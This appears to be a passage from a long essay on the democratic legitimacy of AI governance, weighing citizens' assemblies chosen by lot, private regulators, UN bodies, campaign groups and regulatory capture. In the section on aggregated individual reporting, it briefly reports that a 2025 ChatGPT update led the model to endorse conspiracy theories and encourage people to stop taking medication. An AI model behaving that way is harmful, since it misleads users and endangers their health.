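Some defenders would go further and say that legitimacy depends on results. Most people don't know how their country licenses vaccines, but they accept the system because the vaccines work. If a handful of officials and engineers prevented an AI catastrophe, few people would complain that they hadn't been consulted. The philosopher Holm similarly argues that the legitimacy of algorithms used to make referral decisions depends entirely on their accuracy and fairness.

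Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, compare this appeal to results with how people justify criminal trials. A trial has a fairly clear aim, to convict the guilty and only the guilty, so we can ask how often a procedure achieves it. The aims of AI governance are harder to state. People might want systems that improve lives, do not discriminate, make money and use little energy, and these aims often conflict. Whoever ranks them decides what counts as a good result, so the appeal to results depends on an earlier choice that results cannot justify.

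It is also hard to tell whether a disaster has been prevented. If no model contributes to an attack for five years, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than experts feared. The company that ran the safeguards is poorly placed to judge which, yet seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors. An appeal to results needs an independent judge with access to the evidence, so it still depends partly on process.

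There is some evidence that people care about process for its own sake. Wielinga and Buijsman cite many studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision when they thought the procedure was fair, whether or not the decision favoured them. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among group members. People thought the algorithm was fairer when their group could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect.

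Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that people value being heard. They admit it could also mean that people checked the alternatives, found none better and trusted the division for that reason, which would fit the results argument well. Another study they describe, by Martin and Waldman, found that people rejected an algorithm's decision when it rested on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds, even if it was favourable. When the grounds were acceptable, a good outcome made the decision seem more legitimate.

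These studies measure perceived legitimacy, and in fairly small matters. Someone who wants a say in how her group shares out goods might be happy to leave decisions about biological weapons to specialists. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two objections to expert rule. One is that it leads to worse consequences, such as greater inequality. The other is that it imposes some people's values on others, which is wrong whatever the consequences. Even if experts' decisions always had good results, that would answer only the first objection.

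### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) questions whether it makes sense to demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich argues that participation takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so we need a reason to demand it. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*, he recognises three such reasons: an institution may coerce people, its effects may pervade their lives, or it may involve them in a scheme of cooperation, as a tax system does. States do all of these things, but in his view AI systems do none of them on their own. When a court uses an algorithm to help decide on bail, for example, the court, not the algorithm, coerces people and owes them a justification.

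Much of the proposed participation is therefore redundant, because courts, ministries and regulators already answer to democratic institutions. Himmelreich would have those institutions make the broad decisions, such as the standards a system must meet, and leave detailed ones, such as the choice of training data, to developers. He adds that the burden of participation leads to injustice. A cleaner with two jobs, for instance, has less time for evening meetings than a retired lawyer. He also argues that participation creates moral blind spots, since the public can overlook things too, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it, because a majority can vote for an unjust system.

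His conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out collective decisions, and Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that he favours deliberation in AI governance. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) similarly prefers indirect democratic oversight because direct participation may be cumbersome and burden citizens heavily. It adds that AI systems could make it easier for people to contest decisions about them, so indirect oversight should not mean a low standard.

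The Dutch benefits scandal that Alrawi describes is a good test of the argument. The tax authority coerced Franciska Manuputty, and its use of nationality was already illegal, so Himmelreich seems right that better administration would have helped her more than a public meeting about algorithms. But the harm came partly from the choice of a single variable, a detail of the kind he would leave to developers. Such a choice can be a political decision, and officials may notice this only after people have lost their homes.

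Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, in the broad sense that nobody can opt out of it now that hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. This stretches the word "coerce", since nobody can easily opt out of the electricity grid either, and most people are content for a regulator to supervise it. Their more useful reply is that they want only representative groups of the people affected to take part, which would cost far less than the mass participation Himmelreich has in mind.

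Himmelreich was also writing before ChatGPT. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the number has grown since. Frontier models could also harm people who have never used one. How much of that risk to accept is surely a broad decision in Himmelreich's sense, and companies currently decide much of it. His argument is therefore a better defence of strong public regulators than of the current arrangement.

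### Private regulators with a public licence

A regulator can only do this job if it understands the industry. The policy analyst Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and often short of money. They also know less than the firms they regulate, so they tend to defer to those firms. A single powerful AI agency would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, from lawyers to teachers. Ball thinks legislatures should settle conflicts between such interests and everyone else, because these are political questions.

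Ball's alternative is a market in regulation. A legislature would set up a public commission, with some members appointed by the president and Congress. The commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. AI developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued in tort, the law of civil wrongs, when a customer misused its model to harm someone else, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found that a private regulator had been negligent, it could revoke the licence, and every developer under that regulator would lose its protection. Ball hopes this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

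Ball's proposal has more public authority than the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors but has no statute behind it, because a legislature would create the system and could abolish it. But the private bodies would decide what counts as safe enough, under few restrictions, and Ball would deny the commission broad power to make rules. He suggests that lawmakers could later set targets, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents, which would return some of the decision about acceptable risk to elected officials.

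Another difficulty is keeping the regulators independent of the AI industry. Ball expects some of their staff to come from it, and suggests limiting how many do and requiring them to sell their shares. One of his main inspirations is a paper that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The commission might also hesitate to use its main power, revoking a regulator's licence, if that regulator certified most of the leading developers, because doing so would punish careful developers along with careless ones.

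The scheme is voluntary for developers, but people harmed by a misused model would lose their right to sue its maker whether or not they agreed. Ball objects to leaving the matter to the courts partly because judges and randomly chosen juries, with no particular expertise, would write the first standards for AI. That worry about consistency is reasonable, but juries are among the few bodies in American government where ordinary people chosen by lot make binding decisions, and the proposal would take this question away from them.

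### Authority that comes from states

None of this helps people outside the country that makes the law. The traditional answer is that their own governments represent them, and the United Nations is the broadest forum for this. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay contrasted the Panel with the G7 lunch. Its members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and write an annual summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

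The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for governments to discuss those findings and compare their own rules. Companies, researchers and civil society groups may also take part. The founding resolution gives no place to citizens chosen by lot, so ordinary people are represented by their governments or by organisations that speak for them.

The UN bodies have a far better claim to speak for the world than the G7 governments and their invited guests. But many UN member states are not democracies, so Buchanan and Keohane's objection to state consent applies to the UN bodies. These bodies also cannot bind states or companies. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi.

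Ball doubts that global governance is feasible, since each country has a right to decide how it uses AI and enforcing even a few common limits might require worldwide surveillance. He expects private regulators to work across borders more easily than governments can. The political scientists Erman and Furendal argue in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that technology companies may make global AI governance more transparent and accountable, but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic. Private regulators would face much the same objection abroad, because only the legislature that licensed them could take their licences away.

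## The argument for citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

Elected politicians have so far largely left companies to decide how much danger from AI is acceptable. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to put such questions to a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people picked by lottery. They believe the lottery, or sortition, gives these people a fair claim to speak for everyone else and keeps them free of pressures that politicians and industry experts face.

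### From the question to the official answer

A ministry, city council or company commissions the assembly, sets its question and normally hires an independent team to run it. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who compared 289 such exercises for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, advise commissioners to choose a question that allows several answers and spells out the trade-offs. "Should AI be safe?" does neither. "When should the government delay the release of an AI model, given that delay also holds back its benefits?" comes closer. The commissioner should also publicly promise to respond to the result. According to DemocracyNext's practical guide, *Before the Assembly*, securing that promise and designing the assembly takes at least two months, and the lottery can take two more.

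The lottery usually has two stages. Organisers first write to a random sample of the population, from about 2,000 people in a small town to 30,000 in a whole country. They then draw the members, typically between 30 and 200, from those who say yes. They decide beforehand how many seats go to each sex, age group, region and level of income or education, so that the assembly resembles the population. Some people never get a letter, because an electoral roll leaves out residents who are not citizens and a postal list leaves out people with no fixed address. Of the 172 exercises for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, 44% paid their members and 43% offered nothing. Himmelreich's worry about who can spare the time applies mainly to the unpaid ones.

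The members then spend several sessions learning about the subject. Experts gave talks and answered questions in 79% of the exercises with data on this stage, but members had the right to ask for more information and call their own speakers in only 35%. Companies and campaign groups are supposed to make their case on equal terms. An AI executive would therefore appear as a witness, and the members would question her and hear from her critics. At the G7 lunch, by contrast, the company heads sat beside the people making the decisions.

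Discussion alternates between small groups and full sessions. Facilitators, who should have no stake in the outcome, draw out quiet members, restrain talkative ones and keep their own opinions to themselves. Members often write the recommendations in their own words, sometimes with help. In France's climate convention, for example, lawyers helped draft proposals that parliament could debate directly.

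Citizens' assemblies usually require more than a bare majority to adopt a recommendation. A common rule of thumb is that about 80% of members must be able to live with it, though Kyi and colleagues give 75% as a frequent threshold. Proposals that fall short may go into a minority report. Kyi and colleagues also cite a study in which three-quarters of proposals had more than 90% support. Such high support may reflect real common ground, but members may also have dropped the most divisive ideas before the vote or worded them vaguely.

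Finally, the commissioner responds to each recommendation with reasons, according to the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox*. Nearly all assemblies are advisory, so the commissioner usually need not accept any of the recommendations. Most exercises take six or seven months from start to finish, but full citizens' assemblies meet on average for about 19 days spread over 47 weeks.

### Why organisers balance the sample

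Organisers reserve seats because a plain lottery can leave a group with too few members or none. Suppose a plain lottery picks 40 members from the whole population. Each draw has a 0.98 probability of missing a group that makes up 2% of the population, perhaps the speakers of a minority language, so the chance that the group has no member is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. For a group of 10%, the chance is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. This larger group's fair share is four seats, but about 22% of such assemblies would include two of its members or fewer.

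With 150 members, the chance of missing the 2% group falls to about 5%. Organisers can ensure that both groups are included by reserving four of the 40 seats for the larger group and one for the smaller. They cannot do this for every small minority, though, and a single member can hardly speak for everyone who shares her language.

Balancing also corrects for who volunteers. If people in the 10% group accept invitations half as often as everyone else, they make up only about 5% of the pool, and a plain draw would pick none of them about 11.5% of the time. In a pool of 1,000 people, about 53 would come from this group. With four seats reserved for the group, each of the 53 has a 7.5% chance of selection, compared with 3.8% for each of the other 947. This treats volunteers unequally but gives everyone in the population the same chance of a seat, because people in the group are half as likely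 to volunteer and twice as likely to be picked if they do.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) confirms that exactly equal chances of selection are mathematically impossible when organisers must correct a skewed pool, so the aim is to keep them as equal as possible. This is harder with several quotas at once, because a volunteer's chance depends on her combination of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) reported that the methods then in use guaranteed volunteers no minimum chance and could give almost no chance to people with certain combinations, such as, hypothetically, young rural men with degrees.

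Researchers have since written algorithms that make people's chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead proposes making the draw as random as possible. This would have the same effect as drawing panels at random until one fits the quotas, but the algorithm is much faster, and organisers would need to justify only the quotas.

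A selection algorithm can balance only the traits that organisers have measured. People who volunteer to discuss AI may be more enthusiastic about it, or more afraid of it, than people who decline the invitation. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how worried they were about climate change and balanced the answers, while the French convention used demographic traits alone. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė see a case for each approach. Age and region predict opinion poorly, but the public may suspect that organisers who balance opinions are trying to fix the result.

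### Why use a lottery at all

Landemore's case for the lottery starts from equality. In an election, voters choose people who stand out, and in practice it helps to have money, connections and the right accent. Most citizens will never hold office. A lottery gives every citizen the same chance of being chosen, and if members change often, power stays open to everyone over time even though only a few hold it at once.

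The value of that chance depends on the number of seats. In a country of 50 million adults, one assembly of 100 gives each adult a chance of one in 500,000. In *Lottocracy*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing elected parliaments with 20 legislatures chosen by lot, each with 450 members and a single subject. The odds of serving at some point in one's life would then be about 12%, according to a review of the book by Greene (2026). An occasional assembly on AI gives each person a much smaller chance of serving. It offers most people the knowledge that someone rather like them probably took part, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that this is no reason to defer to what the assembly decides.

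Another argument is that members have no campaign to fund and no seat to defend. In Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, Guerrero says that politics without campaign promises, advertising and re-election could escape the control of wealthy corporate interests. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg describes how a lottery prevents powerful people from influencing who is picked. They also cannot sway members with the prospect of a career, as a bank can with the official who regulates it, because a bus driver who serves for three weeks does not expect a job in finance. Ordinary members also do not share the habits and blind spots of a political class. Ball's private regulators, by contrast, would hire some of their staff from the AI industry.

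Bagg nevertheless opposes letting randomly chosen citizens write laws. Law-making is so open-ended that members would depend on facilitators and experts to tell them their options, and lobbyists would target the facilitators. Even with members chosen by lot, someone still has to choose the witnesses and write the briefing papers. An assembly on AI would be especially exposed to this lobbying because the companies hold much of the best information about frontier models. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* adds that the safeguards Guerrero proposes against capture by lobbyists might work just as well for elected legislatures.

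Supporters also argue that diverse groups reason better. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, drawing on Landemore's work, say that experts tend to have similar information and reinforce one another's views. Landemore herself argues that because nobody knows in advance which problems will come up, nobody can say whose experience will matter, so the safest course is to leave no one out. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a panel that included one foreign parent claiming childcare benefit might well have asked early on how the algorithm used nationality.

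The diversity argument is weaker where specialists already have a reliable method. Ten cryptographers will find the flaw in a cipher sooner than ten people picked at random. A mixed group also gains from its variety only if its members can recognise a good point. Bagg also argues that a fully representative sample typically needs thousands of people, far too many for a proper discussion.

The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, gives three reasons in *Nation in a Room* why ordinary polls may miss people's considered judgements. One person's opinion has almost no effect on a national decision, so it is rational not to spend evenings studying AI policy. Some respondents have no opinion and invent one for the interviewer. And people mostly talk to those who already agree with them.

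A deliberative poll tries to remove these obstacles for a small sample. openDemocracy's *Deliberative polling* explains that participants have a reason to learn because each person's view counts in a small group, and that they receive balanced briefings and question competing experts. Center for American Progress' *Deliberation Day*, which proposes a national holiday for such discussions, reports that opinions often change a great deal and become better informed and more consistent with people's basic values.

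But biased briefing papers would change minds too, so a shift in opinion does not show that the new opinion is better. The new opinion is also hypothetical, since it is what the public would think if everyone had done the reading. The strongest argument for deliberation may be that it can reveal trade-offs. The polling Rose cites shows strong American support for regulating AI, but learning what people would give up to get it takes a longer conversation.

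### Applying the idea to AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that the United States needed a new agency to regulate AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed out that neither man had mentioned the public in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. They proposed assemblies that would agree on the limits of AI and a bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would write more specific policies, and the United Nations would commission a global assembly. Online platforms would gather views from many more people. Taiwan, where Tang was digital minister, already used one called Pol.is to find points of agreement in large consultations.

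Under the proposal, several groups, including leaders in AI, would design and organise the assembly. This is odd, because much of the proposal's appeal comes from independence from industry. Two of the authors also had ties to the tech industry. Landemore was advising an OpenAI programme on democratic input, and Sorota worked for Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative co-founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Schmidt Futures also supported some of Landemore's work. These ties do not make the argument wrong, but the public would want to know about them in a real assembly.

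The article did not say whether governments or companies would have to follow the assemblies' decisions. Advocates have since paid more attention to this. Some contributors to *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection of essays by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025), warn that digital participation can attract many people and still have no influence unless an institution has committed to act.

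### How much power to hand over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to describe that commitment. Its "Democracy Levels" rate, from 0 to 5, how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The paper illustrates the levels with rules on how AI may be used to persuade people, and the table below treats these as one company's rules for its own models.

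| Level | What passes from the company to the public | The company's rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Company staff write the rules |
| 1 | A chance to inform the decision | An assembly makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it sees fit |
| 2 | Writing the decision | The assembly writes finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
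| 3 | The final word | The rules bind the company, unless an agreed check finds that they cannot be carried out |
| 4 | Control over when the public is asked | A binding assembly starts automatically on a condition set in advance, such as the deployment of a new model |
| 5 | Control over the system itself | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how assemblies take place |

Ovadya and colleagues modelled their levels on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can make a level 3 decision binding for a limited time, such as two years. Outsiders can check these levels more easily than IAP2's scale, because the levels depend on who holds particular powers, such as the veto, rather than on what an organiser promises.

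On this scale, Anthropic's experiment in drafting a constitution with members of the public reached roughly level 1, because the company had not set criteria beforehand for editing, accepting or rejecting what they wrote. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at level 1, according to a team that included two Meta researchers. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to be representative. The scale measures how much power a company has given up, so a company can reach a high level by giving power to an unrepresentative group. In these examples, neither company has given binding power to a representative group.

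For this reason, Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, including how representative and well informed the participants are and whether the public trusts it. They warn that moving up the levels with a poor process could commit an organisation to a bad decision.

The biggest step is probably from level 2 to level 3, where the company loses its veto. To take it, a company needs a legal or technical way to bind itself, because its leaders could otherwise withdraw the promise when keeping it hurt the company. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power would be better for companies than forced regulation, antitrust action or a collapse in public trust. That may be true in the long run, but a company would have to give up its veto now to avoid regulation that may never come.

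### What to ask an assembly

Ovadya and colleagues do not want every decision made at level 5. They see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision affects outsiders, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. They agree that people without expertise should not make technical decisions. The guidance that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce likewise rules out questions that are solely technical or need an immediate response.

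Xiyue's (2026) blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* uses these principles to sort the tasks an assembly should and should not take on. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, which takes time but no special training, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and information that may be dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly should help set limits in advance on what officials may do, and could review afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

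For the biological weapons threshold discussed earlier, an assembly would spend some months deciding how much added danger to accept in return for medical progress, and how long officials may hold back a model without going to court. If testers found two years later that a new model gave a novice real help with a pathogen, specialists would work out why, and officials would stop the release that evening. Another group of citizens would later examine whether the officials had kept within their limits, and whether they would have treated a smaller company the same way.

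Bagg's work most strongly supports the last of these tasks. He proposes "citizen oversight juries", whose members would have to serve, like court jurors, for a few days to a few weeks. Each jury would hear an advocate for each side, then answer a narrow question, such as whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public one. Members would need little training, so facilitators would have less opportunity to steer them.

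The same reasoning makes Bagg's position harder to reconcile with Xiyue's first task, because a question about a society's values is much more open-ended. A narrow question about one kind of risk would reduce the problem, though whoever worded it would gain some of the influence that worries Bagg. When reviewing conduct, jurors judging whether officials were right to stop a model may need to see the dangerous details that were a reason for keeping assemblies out of the diagnosis. Xiyue does not address this difficulty.

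## The argument that deliberation without power serves the powerful

Some of the sharpest critics of citizens' assemblies want more democracy. They agree that companies and officials have too much control over AI, but doubt that a panel chosen by lot would reduce it. In their view, an assembly that only advises could make the current decision-makers look better while leaving them in control of every decision, and an assembly with binding power would move decisions from one small group to another. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the fullest case against binding assemblies, chiefly in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*.

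### Lafont's charge of blind deference

*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) starts from the idea that people govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they must obey. Those who win a political argument therefore owe the losers reasons that address the losers' own views, however wrong those views seem.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, still accepts that people may leave decisions to others on subjects they know nothing about, as long as they have some reason to expect the decision they would have made themselves with the facts and time to think. A voter who picks a party for its values has such a reason, even if the party later disappoints her. Lafont calls deference without such a reason blind, as when a voter chooses between candidates by tossing a coin.

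Supporters of the lottery say outsiders can trust an assembly because its members are like them. Lafont agrees in one sense, since the members are ordinary people with no hidden agenda. But they cannot all share an outsider's values, because a representative sample reproduces the public's disagreements. Suppose 100 citizens vote 70 to 30 to accept a slightly higher risk of AI misuse in return for faster medical research. A woman who was not there cannot tell from the lottery which side she would have joined, and both sides heard the same witnesses. She could read the published reasons and make up her own mind, but then, as Lafont says, she would be trusting herself rather than the assembly.

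Deliberation also weakens the resemblance between the panel and the public. Members start with roughly the same views as the rest of the country, but after several weekends of briefings many have changed their minds, as intended, while everyone else has not. Supporters therefore cannot claim both that the verdict improves on public opinion and that it represents what the public thinks. If they rely only on the quality of the decision, Lafont sees no reason for the panel to mirror the citizenry at all. Organisers could add foreigners with useful knowledge, or remove biased members as courts remove biased jurors.

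People outside the assembly also cannot hold its members accountable. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, point out that nobody gave the members a mandate and that they never face re-election, whereas a politician who ignores her voters may lose her seat. Lafont argues that the arrangement would be undemocratic even if the public had agreed to it and could cancel it, because people who handed every decision to a dictator on those terms would not be living in a democracy.

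The weakest step is probably Lafont's claim that outsiders have no more reason to identify with an assembly's majority than with its minority. If the panel mirrors the public and 80 of its 100 members back a proposal, an outsider who knows nothing else should think there is about a four in five chance that she would have backed it too. Lafont accepts something close to this in reply to the philosopher Robert Goodin, when she agrees that a citizen who defers to majority rule because it usually gets her what she wants is not deferring blindly. But this reassures only people with no reason to expect to be in the minority. Someone whose religion gives her unusual views on embryo research may know beforehand that she would side with the 20.

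### Landemore's answer

This argument challenges Landemore's position more than most, because she would rather have lawmakers chosen by lot than elected. In a 2022 symposium on her book *Open Democracy*, she responded to the related objection that her model leaves little room for the people as a whole, though she did not answer Lafont by name. She replied that citizens would keep the right to launch proposals and call referendums, and that the system needs occasional mass votes to be legitimate. She added that elected parliaments over-represent wealthy, urban, educated men far more than citizens' assemblies do.

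The comparison with parliaments does not answer Lafont's objection, because voters choose politicians for their programmes and can dismiss them, however unrepresentative they are. Referendums are a better answer, since anyone who dislikes an assembly's decision can appeal to the whole electorate. *On blind deference in Open Democracy* (2023) accepts that referendums would give citizens control, but predicts that they would also make the system unstable, because voters who had missed the briefings would often disagree with assembly members who had attended, and would challenge one law after another. Nobody has tested this prediction. Landemore concedes that no large modern democracy has done without elections.

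The two sides still disagree about whether the right to overturn a decision is enough to make it citizens' own, or whether they must also have taken part in the reasoning. In *The Oasis and the Mirage*, Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French citizens' assemblies, thinks both sides focus too much on the concept of an assembly and neglect what happens in real ones. He doubts that anyone would declare, "You must obey me, because I am like you." With no other claim to authority, an assembly would probably have to win the public's consent by explaining itself, as Lafont wants.

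Hardly any public exercise on AI has had binding power, so the blind deference objection applies mostly to proposals. The advisory exercises that companies and governments run are instead criticized for having too little power.

### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", the use of public involvement to make a decision look democratic without letting it affect the decision. They point out that billions of web users already help build and improve AI, sometimes without realising it. Someone who picks out images to prove to a website that she is human, or carries a phone that feeds traffic predictions, does unpaid work for an AI system. They describe consultation as short projects, such as workshops, with no lasting commitment to the people consulted, and contrast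 both kinds of participation with "participation as justice", a long partnership that also benefits the people affected. They doubt that companies can offer this, because a company wants its product to spread everywhere at little extra cost, and a partnership has to be built from scratch in each place.

A citizens' panel on AI is closest to consultation. Sloane and colleagues use city planning to show how consultation can go wrong. Some cities require public workshops before they grant permits, and experts may hold them without taking the participants' needs into account. Product design has a similar history. In Scandinavia in the 1970s, workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American corporations adopted the method for office equipment in the 1970s and 80s. The corporations wanted better products in less time and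 at lower cost, and they partly succeeded, but the people who took part did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

The body that commissions a panel has a good deal of control even if it acts honestly. It chooses the question, so a company can ask how its chatbot should discuss politics and never ask whether it should build a more powerful model. It can schedule the panel after it has fixed the launch date, and it decides which recommendations to ignore. Independent facilitators and balanced briefings protect the discussion itself but don't limit this control, so a company could follow all the best advice on running an assembly without risking anything it minded losing.

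Online tools make such exercises cheaper. In the collection by Barry and colleagues, the warning about online participation without influence draws partly on the Obama administration's digital projects. Other contributors object to AI simulations that replace citizens altogether.

Accusations of participation-washing are easy to make but hard to prove. Sloane and colleagues wrote before AI companies began holding large public exercises, and they describe no case of an AI developer consulting people and then ignoring them. An organiser may have a good reason to reject a recommendation, and it may accept every recommendation because it asked only about things it already planned to do. A more revealing test is whether the organiser made a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made.

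### Who gets heard in the room

The political scientist Lynn Sanders made a different objection in her 1997 article *Against Deliberation*, arguing that people do not enter a discussion as equals. She drew on studies of American juries, in which men tended to talk more than women and jurors tended to pick high-status men to lead them. Deliberation also favours a calm, general way of arguing, which comes more easily to people with more education. Someone who speaks angrily about her own case can seem unreasonable even when she is right. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own stories in their own way, without first having to seek common ground with their listeners.

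On an AI panel, a software engineer would find the briefing papers easy to follow. A cleaner who lost shifts to a scheduling algorithm might know more about what such systems do to people, but be less sure that her story counted as an argument. In response to this kind of worry, Landemore says that facilitators try to restrain privileged speakers, and that the most sophisticated studies, all of deliberative polls, find no sign that the wealthy and educated have more influence. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants in a deliberative poll answer a private questionnaire at the end, while members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on a text, which may give fluent speakers more of an advantage.

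*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar to testimony on a large scale. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience, and an administrator would look for patterns and act on them. The paper cites an example from April 2025, when ChatGPT users complained online that an update had made the model endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Users did not have to be eloquent or give up a weekend to raise the problem, but the company still decided what to do. The paper also notes that complaints on social media catch only the problems that spread easily. It would let a government agency or non-profit run the reporting system instead of the company. Even then, people who did not know that an algorithm had turned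 them down would have nothing to report.

### Pressure that companies cannot decline

Critics who make this argument mostly want forms of participation that a company or ministry cannot ignore. They would give unions and campaign groups permanent seats on the bodies that write the rules, because permanent delegates can hold companies to their promises after a citizens' assembly has disbanded. They also want rules on conflicts of interest. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral. Unions can go further and strike. Above all, these critics want binding law, with penalties for breaking it.

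The People's AI Action Plan shows the approach in practice. A coalition of American technology, consumer, labour, economic and environmental justice groups launched it in 2025 to oppose the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote, the coalition accused the White House of letting large technology companies write its plan and of promoting AI "that's used on us, not by us". The groups published rival demands under their own name and set out to win support for them, rather than asking the administration to convene a panel.

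Another option is for non-profits to sue the leading developers under an American state's consumer protection law and ask a judge to stop them from building more advanced models. Companies can ignore an assembly's report but not a lawsuit, and a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. But the judge would be deciding whether the companies broke the law, which is a narrower question than how much danger from AI the public should accept. If the non-profits won, a few organisations and a court in one American state would have halted the development of a technology that more than a billion people use. Anyone who objects to 100 randomly chosen citizens making that decision should object to this too.

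### Who elected the campaigners?

Nobody outside these groups voted for their leaders. Union members do elect theirs, but only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. Landemore asked who the "we" is in "We Must Act Now", and the same question applies to the coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan, which promised to put "the needs of everyday Americans" ahead of corporate profits. Birhane and colleagues cite surveys in which large majorities worry about AI and want stronger regulation, but people can want stronger regulation and still disagree with much of what a particular coalition proposes.

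Lafont gives the best defence of organised groups. If she trusts Oxfam's recommendations on poverty, she says, she cannot also trust the opposite recommendations from the Chamber of Commerce. People know what each organisation stands for, so they do not follow one blindly. On this view, a campaign group does not need to represent everybody, because it openly takes a side.

That works when people choose whom to follow, but less well when an official hands out seats on a committee, because the official then decides how many go to Oxfam and how many to the Chamber of Commerce. Some people, such as job applicants whom an algorithm will reject next year, have no organisation to represent them. Landemore makes a similar point about open meetings in ancient Athens, where farmers rarely came and skilled orators could sway the crowd. In the fourth century BC the Athenians moved some of the assembly's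 powers to panels chosen by lot. Professional campaigners have a similar advantage today, so Sanders's complaint about unequal speakers applies to them at least as much as to an engineer on a citizens' panel.

Lafont and Urbinati would combine citizens' initiatives with citizens' assemblies. Civil society groups would collect a fairly small number of signatures for a proposal, and an assembly would examine and improve it. Parliament would then have to debate and decide on it, or voters would decide in a referendum. For instance, a union might propose requiring developers to get an outside auditor's approval before releasing a frontier model. The assembly would question the union and the companies, and perhaps add an exception for small developers.

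Under this scheme the company would no longer choose the question, the union would not have to claim that it spoke for everyone, and nobody would have to obey the assembly. The scheme would also give other citizens a reason to pay attention. Lafont and Urbinati think the public has ignored most assemblies because it had nothing to do. But companies can collect signatures too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent about $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors. An AI developer could easily afford to do the same, and the assembly would then examine a proposal the developer had written.

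## Whether industry's presence becomes influence over the rules

Uber and Lyft wrote the rule they wanted, paid for the campaign and won the vote, so their influence on it is clear. Influence over AI rules is seldom so easy to trace. Companies sit on committees, answer consultations and meet officials in private, and the resulting rule suits them in some respects but not in others. Critics often call this regulatory capture, but that is a causal claim, so they have to show that the companies changed the rule.

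### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges it must first say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough to be proved wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry wanted this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the shift must also be consistent or repeated.

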